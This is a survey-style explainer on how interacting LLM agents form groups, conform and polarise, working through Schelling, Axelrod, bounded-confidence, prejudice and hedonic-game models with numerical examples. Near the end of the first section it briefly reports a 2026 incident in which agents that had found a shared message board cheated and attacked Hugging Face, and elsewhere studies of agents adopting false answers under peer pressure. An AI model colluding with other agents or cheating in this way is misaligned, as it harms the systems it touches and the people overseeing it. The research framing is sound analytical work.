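# Coalition formation and shared ideology among interacting AI agents

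## What it means for AI agents to form groups and share views

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its messages and actions over many steps. Developers now run several agents together to plan a job, write the code and review one another's work. On some social platforms, the accounts belong to agents. When agents can choose whom they deal with, they may split into groups, and the members of a group may come to give the same answers to the same questions. Some of those answers may be harmful. Most of the vocabulary for such groups comes from sociology and game theory, which developed it for people and much simpler programs, so it needs some care when applied to LLM agents.

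In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) ran a game in which twelve agents must elect a leader. In every round, each agent casts a vote and sends that vote, with a short message, to exactly two peers it chooses. In the next round, it sees only the messages that others sent to it. The game ends when one candidate has nine of the twelve votes, or after twenty rounds.

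Suppose the messaging rule stays the same, but instead of holding an election, the agents must decide whether to publish a finding now or wait for more checks. After twenty rounds, six agents favour publishing, six favour waiting, and almost every message has been between members of the same six. At least two histories could have produced this pattern.

### Selection and influence

In one history, six agents favoured publishing from the first round. Each agent tried a few peers, kept writing to those who agreed with it and dropped the rest. Agents kept their views but changed their contacts. This is peer selection, an agent's choice of whom to contact, follow, support or work with. In the other history, all twelve agents started undecided and wrote to whichever peers came first on their list. They kept the same contacts, and each agent's views drifted towards what it read. This is social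 influence, a change in an agent's views or behaviour caused by other agents.

An operator who wants to undo the split needs to know whether the agents influenced one another or held their views from the start, because the final round looks the same either way. Removing one persuasive agent early on could have changed the outcome if the agents influenced one another, but it would have done little if they already held their views.

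Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, showed how hard it is to distinguish homophily from contagion by observation alone. In their example, a boy named Ian would jump off a bridge if his friend Joey did. Joey's example might inspire him (contagion), or they might be friends because both like jumping off bridges (homophily). They might also be friends because both like roller-coasters, which reflects a taste for thrills that nobody recorded. Or both might jump because the bridge is collapsing.

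Their proof depends on the unrecorded taste. Joey's behaviour yesterday is a clue to his taste. Friends tend to have similar tastes, so it is also a clue to Ian's, which affects what Ian does today. Joey's past behaviour therefore predicts Ian's present behaviour even if neither boy has any effect on the other. Observing the taste, or at least the part of it that drives either the friendship or the behaviour, helps to distinguish influence from similarity. Very strong assumptions about the process might also help, but watching the pair for longer does not.

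The two obvious hidden traits that could explain why agents in a group share views are the instructions in their prompts and their backbone model, the language model that generates their responses. Agents may also share views because of something in their surroundings, such as a web page that every agent in the group read. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding, which arises because people who share ties also tend to share surroundings. A researcher who runs the agents can separate these explanations much more easily than a sociologist studying people, because she knows the backbones and prompts, can assign contacts at random, and can rerun a conversation with one agent's message removed. Someone who only collects posts from a public platform can usually do none of this.

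LLM agents can both seek out similar peers and become more like the peers they have. In a network simulated in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), agents first formed ties with others whose texts scored alike on gendered language, and later adjusted their own style towards their neighbours'. But the strength of one tendency is a poor guide to the strength of the other. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) compared LLMs with human participants on both. Others' opinions moved the LLMs more than the humans in 11 of 12 comparisons, eight of them statistically significant, yet the LLMs tended to choose peers whose beliefs were slightly further from their own than the humans did.

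### Coalitions, factions and shared ideology

A coalition is a subset of agents that cooperate with, agree with or depend on one another more than on outsiders. Older work on multi-agent systems used a simpler idea. *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms* (Horling and Lesser, 2005) treats every subset of a population as a potential coalition, and says that agents generally form one for a specific purpose and dissolve it when the need has passed. For example, three delivery agents might pool their vans to win a contract, and they would need to agree on little beyond how to divide the payment.

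A group held together by shared attitudes should outlast any particular task, because its members seek one another out for how they answer some range of questions. A simple test is to give the same agents a new task, leave their memories in place, and see who writes to whom. The distinction between these groups and groups formed for a task is not sharp, since agents working together read one another's messages and may grow alike.

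Homophily is the tendency to choose peers who resemble oneself. McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) define it by its visible result, a higher rate of contact between similar people than between dissimilar ones. Measuring it therefore requires deciding what counts as similar. Del Giudice and colleagues use a visible label, the model family that the experimenters announce for each agent. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) turns the posts of each agent on the social network Chirper into an average vector of numbers and compares the vectors. This kind of measure picks up shared subjects at least as readily as shared opinions, because two agents who argue with each other about gun control will produce rather similar text.

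A network can also remain one community despite homophily, if each of the twelve agents only slightly prefers its own kind and still writes to other kinds often enough. Del Giudice and colleagues therefore treat homophily as necessary but not sufficient for a faction, a group whose boundary in the interaction data follows a shared identity label. Their agents formed factions around true model names, shuffled names and arbitrary colours. The colours carried no doctrine, so the factions formed around them are a clear example of agents clustering without any evidence of a common outlook.

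Polarization is the division of a population into groups with distant opinions. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports four measures of it: the share of agents near either end of a rating scale, how strongly ratings cluster around two points, the distance between the extremist and ordinary groups, and the spread within the ordinary group. These measures don't always rise together. With three of the four underlying language models in that work, a few extremists drew most of the population to their own pole, which can raise the share of agents near the extremes while the distance between the groups stays small.

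Shared ideology is the most demanding of these terms. It means a set of linked attitudes that members of a group hold in common, keep over time and do not share with outsiders. Whether attitudes are linked is especially hard to test, and the closest tool comes from work on single models. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) asks whether a model's support for a claim persists when the claim is considered together with the model's other commitments. Across 12 LLMs and three domains, beliefs with less of this support changed more when challenged in conversation in 83.3% of the model-domain settings, even among beliefs matched on how probable the model considered them. The study did not test groups, but its result suggests that counting agreements one at a time will miss how firmly agents hold a view.

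### How an LLM agent carries an opinion

In a rule-based simulation, each agent stores its opinion as a number and a formula updates it. If an agent holds 0.2, its only neighbour holds 0.6, and the rule is to move halfway, the agent holds 0.4 in the next round. Chen and colleagues write the general form as

$$s_i^{(t+1)} = F_i\big(s_i^{(t)}, \{s_j^{(t)}\}_{j \in \mathcal{N}(i)}; \Omega\big)$$

where $s_i^{(t)}$ is the state of agent $i$ in round $t$, $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $\Omega$ stands for parameters that the modeller chooses.

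An ordinary LLM agent has no such number. In EXAM, the framework that Chen and colleagues built to place agents with fixed extreme views among ordinary ones, each round begins by assembling a text for every agent:

$$c_i^{(t)} = \mathrm{Concat}\big(p_i,\; m_i^{(t)},\; q^{(t)},\; r_i^{(t)}\big), \qquad y_i^{(t)} \sim P_\theta\big(\cdot \mid c_i^{(t)}\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the agent's instructions or persona, $m_i^{(t)}$ is its memory of earlier rounds, $q^{(t)}$ is the task or question, and $r_i^{(t)}$ is any text it receives from other agents. "Concat" means that the program joins these pieces end to end. The backbone, with its trained parameters $\theta$, then samples a response $y_i^{(t)}$ from its probability distribution over possible continuations of the text.

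A researcher has to ask an agent what it believes, because there is no variable to look up, and the question becomes part of the context that shapes the answer. The same context can yield different answers on different draws, and the same message can change the answers of one backbone model but not another. An apparent opinion may also come from any of several sources. An opinion stored in the agent's memory disappears when the memory is wiped, but if it comes from the model's parameters, every agent on that backbone is likely to share it, even if the agents have never interacted.

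*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treats the claim that a model has beliefs as a hypothesis that can be tested by predicting its outputs. The study put 16 differently worded questions and decisions to a model about each of 500 cases in each of three domains, such as whether a given patient should have a test for kidney disease. It then checked whether one hidden number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For highly capable models it did so well, and the predictions ranked about 80 to 95% of pairs of outputs correctly. Weaker models were much less consistent. The cases all concerned an unknown fact with two possible values, so extending the result to moral or political attitudes is only a reasonable guess. The study also found that a model's beliefs shift as it reasons through a case, so one running copy can hold a view that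 the base model does not.

A designer can restore a numerical degree of belief to an agent. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents whose degree of belief is stored outside the language model. The model interprets incoming messages and puts the current stance into words, but only a fixed rule of probability changes the belief.

The context formula also complicates conformity, which is social influence that moves an agent towards the majority it sees. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) offers a usable test, under which a model conforms if it answers correctly on its own but switches to the wrong answer given by most of its peers. But the model sees its peers only as text, and that text may change its answer even when it mentions no peers. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, repeated a wrong answer to six small open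 models without attributing it to anyone. The models abandoned 66.5% of their initially correct answers, compared with 10.3% when they were only asked to check again. Attributing the repeated answer to numbered persons lowered the rate to 57.4%, while attributing it to a panel of experts raised it to 79.4%.

Much of what looks like deference to a group may be a response to repetition, but probably not all of it. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes informational conformity, where an agent treats others' answers as evidence, from normative conformity, where it goes along with others to fit in. Conformity tended to rise in four of six LLMs when the vote was public, which is harder to explain by repeated text.

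### Four claims and the evidence each needs

A report that agents have "formed a radical faction" can contain four claims: that the agents cluster, that the cluster shares attitudes, that those attitudes are harmful, and that the group acts on them. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the next.

To show that agents cluster, a researcher needs records of who contacted or agreed with whom, and an estimate of how much clustering would occur by chance. Twelve agents that each write to two peers will form some clusters by chance. Del Giudice and colleagues use a permutation test to account for this. They shuffle the group labels among the agents many times, keeping the group sizes fixed, and recompute the measure each time to see whether the real value stands out from the shuffled ones.

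To establish that the members of a group share an attitude, researchers must ask each member separately. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question while three of them pushed a false answer, and questioned each of the other seven privately after every round. Those seven gave the false answer in private in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it in the discussion in only 19.7%. A transcript can therefore hide agreement, and in other settings it may exaggerate it. Researchers must also put the same questions to agents outside the group, because a value that every agent holds cannot distinguish one group from the rest. LLMs are already similar in this respect; *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports strikingly uniform values across ten LLMs, where humans varied widely. To establish a shared ideology, the questions must also cover several linked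 topics, and the answers must persist over time.

Researchers need to set a standard for harm before they look at the results, such as willingness to spread a claim known to be false. The origin of the attitude also matters. When an experimenter writes an extreme position into an agent's prompt, any finding must come from what happens to the agents without such a prompt, because the prompted agent was given its position.

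Evidence of action should come from records of what agents did, such as votes, payments, changed files and tool use, because stated views are a poor substitute. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found substantial gaps between what six LLMs said they valued and the actions they chose. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how stated positions and behaviour shift as text builds up in the context. After debates with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%, while Claude 4 Sonnet changed its position in 24.9% and its behaviour in 40.0%. Agents who do the same thing are acting as a group only if each member's conduct depends on the others, and the natural way to check this is to run the members alone.

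### What each kind of evidence can show

Rule-based models can show that a mechanism is sufficient, for instance that a mild preference for similar peers is enough to split a population under given rules, but not that LLM agents follow those rules. Coalition games have known payoffs, so one can calculate which groups would benefit the agents, but one can infer little about the agents' attitudes from those benefits. Controlled experiments with LLM agents are the best way to separate selection from influence, because the experimenter can change one thing and run the agents again. The results are specific to the backbone models, prompts and networks tested, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading theirs as causal evidence about human societies.

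Data from agent platforms cover far more agents, and interactions that no experimenter arranged. They also bring back the problem of Ian and Joey, because the prompts are usually hidden and a human is sometimes behind the account. Case reports are the strongest evidence about action, since the consequences affect real systems, but they rarely include a comparison group. Anderson raises this difficulty in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* when discussing the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In Anderson's account, the agents that found the others' message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers' example may have served partly to justify what they were doing anyway.

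## Rule-based models of how like-minded groups form

Researchers were simulating the formation of like-minded groups long before LLM agents existed. They usually use agent-based models, in which group patterns arise from rules that each agent follows. The rules below are simple enough to work through by hand, so readers can see how much of an outcome comes from peer selection and how much from social influence. In Schelling's model, agents choose their neighbors but never change themselves. In Axelrod's model and the bounded-confidence models, agents change their views but cannot move. Holme and Newman's model lets agents change both their views and their connections.

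### Schelling's segregation model

In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) asked how much separation between black and white Americans could arise from individual choices about where to live. He left out organised discrimination and differences in income, but did not claim that individual choice mattered more than either.

Schelling's simplest version uses a row of 70 agents, 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order. Each agent wants at least four of its eight nearest neighbours to be of its own kind. In order from left to right, each discontented agent inserts itself at the nearest point that meets this demand, without trying to predict what the others will do. In Schelling's run, 26 agents were discontented at the start. Their moves made eight others discontented, and once those had moved too, everyone was content. The row then consisted of six solid blocks, 81.5% of neighbours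 were of the same kind, and 30 of the 70 agents had no neighbour of the other kind. A row of alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone.

Schelling also ran the process on a board of 208 squares, about 30% of them empty, where an agent's neighbours are those on the eight surrounding squares. When every agent demanded that half of its neighbours be like it, the average share of like neighbours rose from about half to more than four-fifths. When every agent demanded about a third, the separation was slight. Separation increases steeply between those two levels because, with a higher demand, more agents are discontented at the start, each move brings more like agents together, and each move unsettles more of those who were content.

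In one variant, Schelling's agents wanted three neighbours of their own kind and were indifferent to the other kind. The board separated about as much as before, with just over 75% of neighbours alike. An observer who saw only the final board could not tell whether the agents were avoiding the other kind or only seeking their own. Similarly, a cluster in a message log is poor evidence that its members reject outsiders. Schelling worked by hand and warned that his samples were too small for serious generalisation.

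### Axelrod's model of cultural dissemination

Agents in Schelling's model never change type. In *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1997) let agents change and asked why differences persist if people grow more alike whenever they interact.

Axelrod's agents stand on a square grid. According to the model library OpenABM, they cannot move and can interact only with their four adjacent neighbours. An agent's culture is a list of $F$ features, each with one of $q$ possible values, called traits. *The Axelrod model for the dissemination of culture revisited* (Lanchier, 2010) states that neighbours interact at a rate proportional to the number of features they share, and that each interaction gives them one more feature in common.

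In an example with five features, two neighbours who share two of them interact with probability 40% when the program draws them. If they interact, one copies a trait from the other, which raises the probability for their next meeting to 60%. Neighbours who share nothing cannot interact unless a third agent first changes one of them. The process stops when every pair of neighbours is either identical or has nothing in common. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* proves that the process always reaches such a state, although the starting pattern affects which one.

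A short calculation explains most of what Axelrod found. If traits are random at the start, two neighbours share nothing with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{q}\right)^{F}$$

With five features and ten possible traits for each, two randomly generated agents have a 59% chance of having nothing in common. With 15 features, the chance falls to 21% because there are more features on which they could match. With five features and only five possible traits for each, it is 33%. In Axelrod's simulations, fewer separate regions survived when agents had more features, and more survived when each feature had more possible traits. The number of regions also fell when agents could interact over a longer range and, to his surprise, when the grid grew beyond a certain size.

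Of the models here, this one comes closest to producing a shared ideology, since the members of a region end up sharing every trait with each other and none with the adjacent region. But the features have no content, so holding one trait gives an agent no reason to hold another. The traits occur together only because the same neighbours passed them on.

The result is also fragile because the diversity collapses if traits occasionally change at random, as Flache and Macy (2011) note in *Local Convergence and Global Diversity*. A random change can give two strangers a first shared trait, and the copying rule then makes them more alike. Flache and Macy combined homophily with influence from several neighbours together, whereas Axelrod's agents copy one neighbour at a time. This made diversity much more robust, apparently because a group can then suppress a deviation before it spreads. LLM agents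 constantly produce random deviations because they sample their responses, so Axelrod's original model is a doubtful guide to how long their differences would last.

### Bounded confidence

Bounded-confidence models represent an opinion as a number, usually between 0 and 1, and let agents compromise only with those whose opinions are already close. According to *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007), Krause and Hegselmann presented such a model in 2000, and Deffuant and colleagues independently did the same that year.

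In the version that Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, explored in detail, all agents update at the same time. Each finds everyone within a distance $\varepsilon$ of its own opinion, counting itself, and moves to their average:

$$x_i(t+1)=\frac{1}{|I_i(t)|}\sum_{j\in I_i(t)}x_j(t),\qquad I_i(t)=\{j:\ |x_i(t)-x_j(t)|\le\varepsilon\}$$

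Here $x_i(t)$ is the opinion of agent $i$ in round $t$, and $|I_i(t)|$ is the number of agents it takes into account.

Suppose five agents, A to E, hold the opinions 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and let $\varepsilon=0.15$. A and B differ by less than $\varepsilon$, so both move to their average, 0.15. D and E likewise move to 0.85. C differs from every other agent by more than $\varepsilon$, so it stays at 0.5. Neighboring groups are now 0.35 apart, so the opinions stop changing after one round, leaving three groups.

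With $\varepsilon=0.32$ the same agents end in agreement:

| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.267 | 0.500 | 0.733 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.208 | 0.306 | 0.500 | 0.694 | 0.792 |
| 3 | 0.338 | 0.338 | 0.500 | 0.662 | 0.662 |
| 4 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.500 | 0.608 | 0.608 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In the first round, B averages 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and moves to 0.267, while A is too far from C to hear it and moves only to 0.15. B's move then draws A inwards, and from the third round A hears C directly. After that round the two outer pairs are 0.324 apart, slightly too far to hear each other, so C is their only link for one more round. Without C, the other four would have split permanently into pairs at 0.15 and 0.85.

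The outcome changes abruptly at a threshold of 0.3. Any threshold from 0.1 to just under 0.3 leaves the same three groups, but at 0.3 B and D take C's opinion into account and everyone ends up agreeing. Hegselmann and Krause saw something similar with 625 random opinions. They used the same starting opinions each time and ended with 38 distinct views at a threshold of 0.01, two at 0.15 and one at 0.25.

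The two camps form from the outside in. An agent at the edge of the range is influenced only by opinions on one side, so it moves towards the centre. Opinions cluster a little way in from each end, and these clusters attract agents from the thinly populated middle until a gap wider than $\varepsilon$ opens. Hegselmann and Krause show that such a gap never closes. The split does not require hostility between the camps, or even awareness of each other.

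In other simulations, agents considered opinions further from their own on one side than on the other. When this range extended further to the right for all agents, the eventual consensus moved to the right. With a strong enough bias, a large camp formed near the right-hand edge without needing an extremist to lead it there.

The model of Deffuant and colleagues was meant for decisions with financial costs and benefits, such as whether to use less fertiliser and pesticide in return for aid, as *From anti-conformism to extremism* (2015) describes. Its agents meet in random pairs. *Opinion groups formation and dynamics* (2012) gives the rule for a pair whose opinions differ by less than a threshold $d$:

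$$o_i(t+1)=o_i(t)+\mu\,(o_j(t)-o_i(t)),\qquad o_j(t+1)=o_j(t)+\mu\,(o_i(t)-o_j(t))$$

The number $\mu$, at most 0.5, sets how far each agent moves towards the other. *Opinion formation and distribution in a bounded confidence model on various networks* (2017) describes $\mu$ as a measure of caution, and the threshold as a population's tolerance of diverse views.

When agents meet in pairs, the outcome depends on chance. If the same five agents have a threshold of 0.32 and $\mu=0.5$, and B and C happen to meet first, both move to 0.35. C is now 0.45 away from D and can no longer link the two sides, so A, B and C converge on 0.267 while D and E converge on 0.85. In the table, the same agents with the same threshold all reached 0.5, and the only difference is who spoke to whom, and when. LLM agents that exchange private messages are probably closer to pairwise meetings than to an arrangement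 in which everyone hears everyone at once.

### Holme and Newman's network

Holme and Newman (2006), in *Nonequilibrium phase transition in the coevolution of networks and opinions*, built a model in which agents can change both their opinions and their contacts, which none of the models above allows. One parameter, $\phi$, sets the balance between the two.

The program begins with a random network and gives each agent one of many possible opinions at random. At each step it picks an agent. With probability $\phi$, the agent moves the far end of one of its links to a random agent that shares its opinion. With probability $1-\phi$, it keeps its links and adopts the opinion of a random neighbour. The process ends when every link joins agents with the same opinion. Holme and Newman call this the consensus state, although the population may be split into many groups that disagree with one another.

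If $\phi=1$, agents only rewire, and each final group consists of the agents who started with the same opinion. If $\phi=0$, agents only copy, and a single opinion takes over each connected part of the network. When agents have enough links, one of these parts contains most of the population. Between these extremes is a phase transition, where the population's overall behaviour switches at a critical value of $\phi$. For networks with an average of four links per agent and ten agents per opinion, the critical value was $0.458\pm0.008$. Below it, one giant community forms, and above it, the population splits into many small ones.

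The critical value varies with the number of links and opinions, and the details depend on how agents rewire. *A multi-opinion evolving voter model with infinitely many phase transitions* (2013) reports infinitely many phase transitions for a variant in which agents rewire without seeking out those who agree with them.

The model also shows why selection is hard to tell from influence. At every value of $\phi$, the final network has perfect agreement within groups and no links between them. Group sizes give some indication of which process dominated, but learning more requires a log that shows whether agents changed their links or their opinions first.

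### What stubborn agents do

A stubborn agent keeps its opinion whatever the others say, while the others compromise. In a bounded-confidence model, agents respond only to opinions close to their own, so whether the stubborn agent eventually wins the others over depends on whether their opinions stay close enough to its own.

If E's opinion is fixed at 0.9 in the five-agent example with a threshold of 0.32, E's influence makes D move towards the centre more slowly than before, but C and the others still pull D away from E. After five rounds D is at 0.554, too far from E to be influenced by it. One round later A, B, C and D agree on 0.489, leaving E alone. The four end up slightly further from E's view than if E had compromised with them. With a threshold of 0.5, the other four reach 0.57 after three rounds and are still close enough for E to influence them. Each later round closes a fifth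 of the remaining gap, so they converge on E's opinion of 0.9.

Agents may also be only partly stubborn. Hegselmann and Krause discuss a model by Friedkin and Johnsen in which each agent returns in every round to its original opinion with weight $g_i$ and gives the rest of the weight to an average of current opinions:

$$x_i(t+1)=g_i\,x_i(0)+(1-g_i)\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j(t)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight that agent $i$ puts on agent $j$. In their example, four agents start at 25, 25, 75 and 85. The third has $g=1$ and never moves, while the others have $g$ between 0.2 and 0.3. They settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The stubborn agent has drawn the others towards its view, but the first two still disagree with it. If enough agents listen to one another, this model allows full agreement only when all agents with any attachment to their starting views started with the same view. Disagreement therefore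 persists when many agents are even slightly stubborn and start with different views.

Stubbornness can also grow over time. Hegselmann and Krause consider an agent that listens to a partner whose opinion never changes, but gives it less weight in each round $t$. The agent still ends up at its partner's opinion if the weight falls as $1/t$, but only halfway there if it falls as $1/t^2$.

When agents meet in random pairs, stubborn agents can prevent opinions from settling. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (2018) reports that extremists with very narrow confidence keep opinions fluctuating in the Deffuant model, much as stubborn agents do in related models. Closed-minded agents do not always have this effect. In simulations of both bounded-confidence models, a mixture of open-minded and closed-minded agents reached consensus even though both thresholds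 were well below what a uniform population would need. Experimenters now also give LLM agents fixed views through their prompts, but no weight $g$ guarantees that the agents hold to those views, so experimenters have to measure whether they do.

### How prejudice spreads when agents copy what pays

The models described so far do not include whether an opinion is useful to its holder. *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups* (Whitaker, Colombo and Rand, 2018) added payoffs, and its agents' attitudes concern how to treat outsiders.

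The simulation has 100 agents who play a donation game. When an agent donates, it loses $c$ and the recipient gains a larger amount $b$, with $c/b$ set at 0.7. The recipient does not repay the donor directly, but donors build a reputation that affects whether others give to them later. If $b=1$, an agent that makes 40 donations and receives 40 earns $40-28=12$. One that receives 40 but makes only 30 earns $40-21=19$, so an agent gains by refusing to donate as long as this does not discourage others from donating to it.

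Each agent has a permanent label that places it in a sub-population, and a prejudice level $\alpha$ of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Its in-group consists of agents with the same label and prejudice level. Before deciding whether to give, an agent compares its own reputation with the recipient's, on a scale from −5 to +5. If the recipient is outside its in-group, the agent first multiplies the recipient's reputation by $1-\alpha$. Giving to anyone of equal or higher reputation came to be the dominant strategy.

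An unprejudiced donor with a reputation of 2 gives to an outsider with a reputation of 3. A donor with the same reputation but $\alpha=0.5$ counts the outsider's reputation as 1.5 and refuses. Its reputation in the wider population falls, but its own group applies the same discount, so it considers the refusal justified and does not penalise it. Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, note that earlier models had already traced favouritism to a double standard of this kind. Under the dominant strategy, even an agent with $\alpha=1$, which values every outsider at zero, refuses them only while its own reputation is above zero.

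A generation lasts 5,000 games. Each agent then has a 10% chance of replacing its strategy, including its prejudice level, with a copy of another agent's. It is more likely to copy agents with high total payoffs, and each copied element has a 1% chance of changing at random. Most experiments ran for 50,000 generations, and Whitaker and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs.

The first experiment began with five equal sub-populations and no prejudiced agents, and everything except the labels could evolve. Prejudice became established within 10,000 generations. It arose through random changes and spread because prejudiced agents gave up nothing to help outsiders while their own group kept helping them. Unprejudiced agents then gave to outsiders who did not give back, and their groups tended to stop helping anyone.

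Whitaker and colleagues then fixed two quantities that had been free to evolve: $S$, the probability that an agent plays with a member of its own group, and $P$, the probability that it copies from its own group. Prejudice stayed low when $S$ was below about 0.2. Agents then depended on outsiders for donations and needed a good reputation among them. Copying from the whole population also reduced average prejudice, even where agents played mostly within their groups, although highly prejudiced agents still appeared from time to time. The same level of cooperation, about 0.7, could come with very different amounts of prejudice:

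| Playing within the group ($S$) | Copying within the group ($P$) | Average prejudice |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 0.5 | 0–0.1 |
| 0.2–0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3–0.4 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6–0.7 |

They also varied the number and relative size of the sub-populations. Prejudice took hold when 90 agents had one label and 10 the other, but not in the same way when the two groups were equal in size. A profitable prejudice spreads faster in a small group because each agent that holds it is a larger share of the group that others copy from. When every agent started fully prejudiced, dividing the population into more sub-populations helped reverse the prejudice, but only if 90% of games were with outsiders. According to the paper, a lower cost of giving would also reduce prejudice, because refusing to give would save less.

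Whitaker and colleagues said that populations of autonomous machines with simple cognitive abilities are "potentially susceptible" to prejudice. Press reports made the stronger claim that this work was evidence robots could develop prejudice by themselves. The researchers' claim follows for machines built like these agents, which discount outsiders to an adjustable degree and copy the most successful settings. The simulation contained no robots, and its designers supplied both the prejudice variable and the rule that groups form around it. The agents raised their levels of prejudice without being instructed to. This is a finding about incentives, and it shows that discrimination does not require sophisticated thought, but it provides little evidence about machines that lack such a variable or way of copying.

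### From a sufficient mechanism to LLM agents

Axelrod described another simulation in the same book as an "existence proof" that simple local rules can generate higher levels of organisation. The phrase fits all of these models, because they show that the outcome needs no further cause. For example, neighbourhoods can separate without anyone wanting separation, and opposed camps can form among agents who only compromise.

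Even when a model reproduces a pattern, a real case of that pattern may have had other causes. *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls Schelling's model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation as practised in America. Similarly, two separate camps of agents could form through bounded confidence, rewiring or a preference for sharing a label, and the final pattern alone may not show which mechanism produced them.

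The rules in these models can be tested on LLM agents. In bounded-confidence models, an opinion beyond some distance from an agent's own has no influence on it. An experimenter could test this by showing an LLM agent views at increasing distances from its own and measuring how far its answer moves. Even if there is a cut-off, estimating it from data is a separate problem. Holme and Newman assume that agents who change contacts choose those who agree with them, a tendency that was weaker in LLMs than in humans in the comparison described earlier. Whitaker and colleagues assume that agents copy whatever succeeds. An ordinary LLM agent's parameters do not change while it runs, so the nearest equivalent may be a developer keeping the prompts of the agents that score best and discarding the rest.

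## Games in which agents choose coalitions

Game theorists study how agents compare groups before joining one. They assume each agent can rank the groups it might belong to, and work out which divisions of the population would last. In the simulation by Whitaker and colleagues, by contrast, payoffs determined which attitudes spread, but no agent compared groups before joining one.

### Hedonic games and three kinds of stability

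In a hedonic game, each agent cares only about who is in its own group. The outcome is a partition, which puts every agent in exactly one group, possibly alone. Drèze and Greenberg (1980) developed the idea in *Hedonic Coalitions: Optimality and Stability* by letting a player's welfare depend on its coalition as well as on what it consumes.

Suppose agents A and B work well together, while C slows them down but benefits from working with them. The table shows each agent's payoff in every possible group.

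| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 | |
| A and C | −1 | | 1 |
| B and C | | −1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A partition is Nash-stable if no agent would rather join another group or be alone, even if other agents objected to the move. The partition in which A and B are together and C is alone is not Nash-stable, because C would gain 3 by joining them. Once C has joined, A and B get 0 and would each rather be alone. None of the five possible partitions of these agents is Nash-stable.

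Individual stability adds a veto, so an agent can join a group only if no member would be worse off. A and B would keep C out, so the same partition is individually stable. It is also core-stable, meaning that no set of agents could all do better by leaving to form their own group.

Suppose A and B each get 2 in the group of three instead of 0. That group becomes Nash-stable, because either of them would get only 1 by leaving alone. But it is not core-stable, because they would each get 3 by leaving together. Research on LLM agents takes these concepts from *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002). The right concept for a real system depends on its software, for example whether a group can refuse new members and whether two agents can plan their exit in private.

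The table shows how much A dislikes C's company but not why. C's slow work could be the reason, and so could its opinions.

### The LLM Coalition Formation Game

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, applied hedonic games to LLM agents that answer questions in teams. Each agent has a score between 0 and 1 for each of several skills, such as mathematics and logic. On each skill, a coalition is as good as its best member, and it pays a cost for coordination that grows faster than its size:

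$$v(S)=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max_{i\in S}c_{ij}-0.15\,|S|^{1.3}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s score on skill $j$, $d$ is the number of skills and $|S|$ is the number of members. The members share the value equally.

The paper illustrates the formula with three agents whose scores are (0.68, 0.30, 0.40), (0.40, 0.65, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.76). It compares the coalition of the first two with the coalition of all three, and concludes that coordination costs can outweigh the benefit of a wider range of skills. The table also includes each agent's value alone, calculated with the same formula.

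| Coalition | Skill | Cost | Value | Share each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Agents 1 and 2 would each get about three times as much alone as in the pair, so the stable outcome in this example is that no coalition forms.

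Even at zero cost, the pair would still do worse together, getting 0.29 each against about 0.45 alone. The best score in a group can never exceed the sum of its members' scores, so an equal share of the group's skill is at most the average of what the members have alone. The cost per member also rises with the group's size. So whatever the scores, at least one member of any coalition of two or more would do better by leaving, and only the partition with everybody alone can be stable.

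Sometimes even that partition is unstable. In an example from the paper's appendix, a strong agent gets 0.85 alone, a weak one gets 0.25 alone, and each gets 0.32 if they team up, so the weak agent always wants to join the strong one, which always wants to leave.

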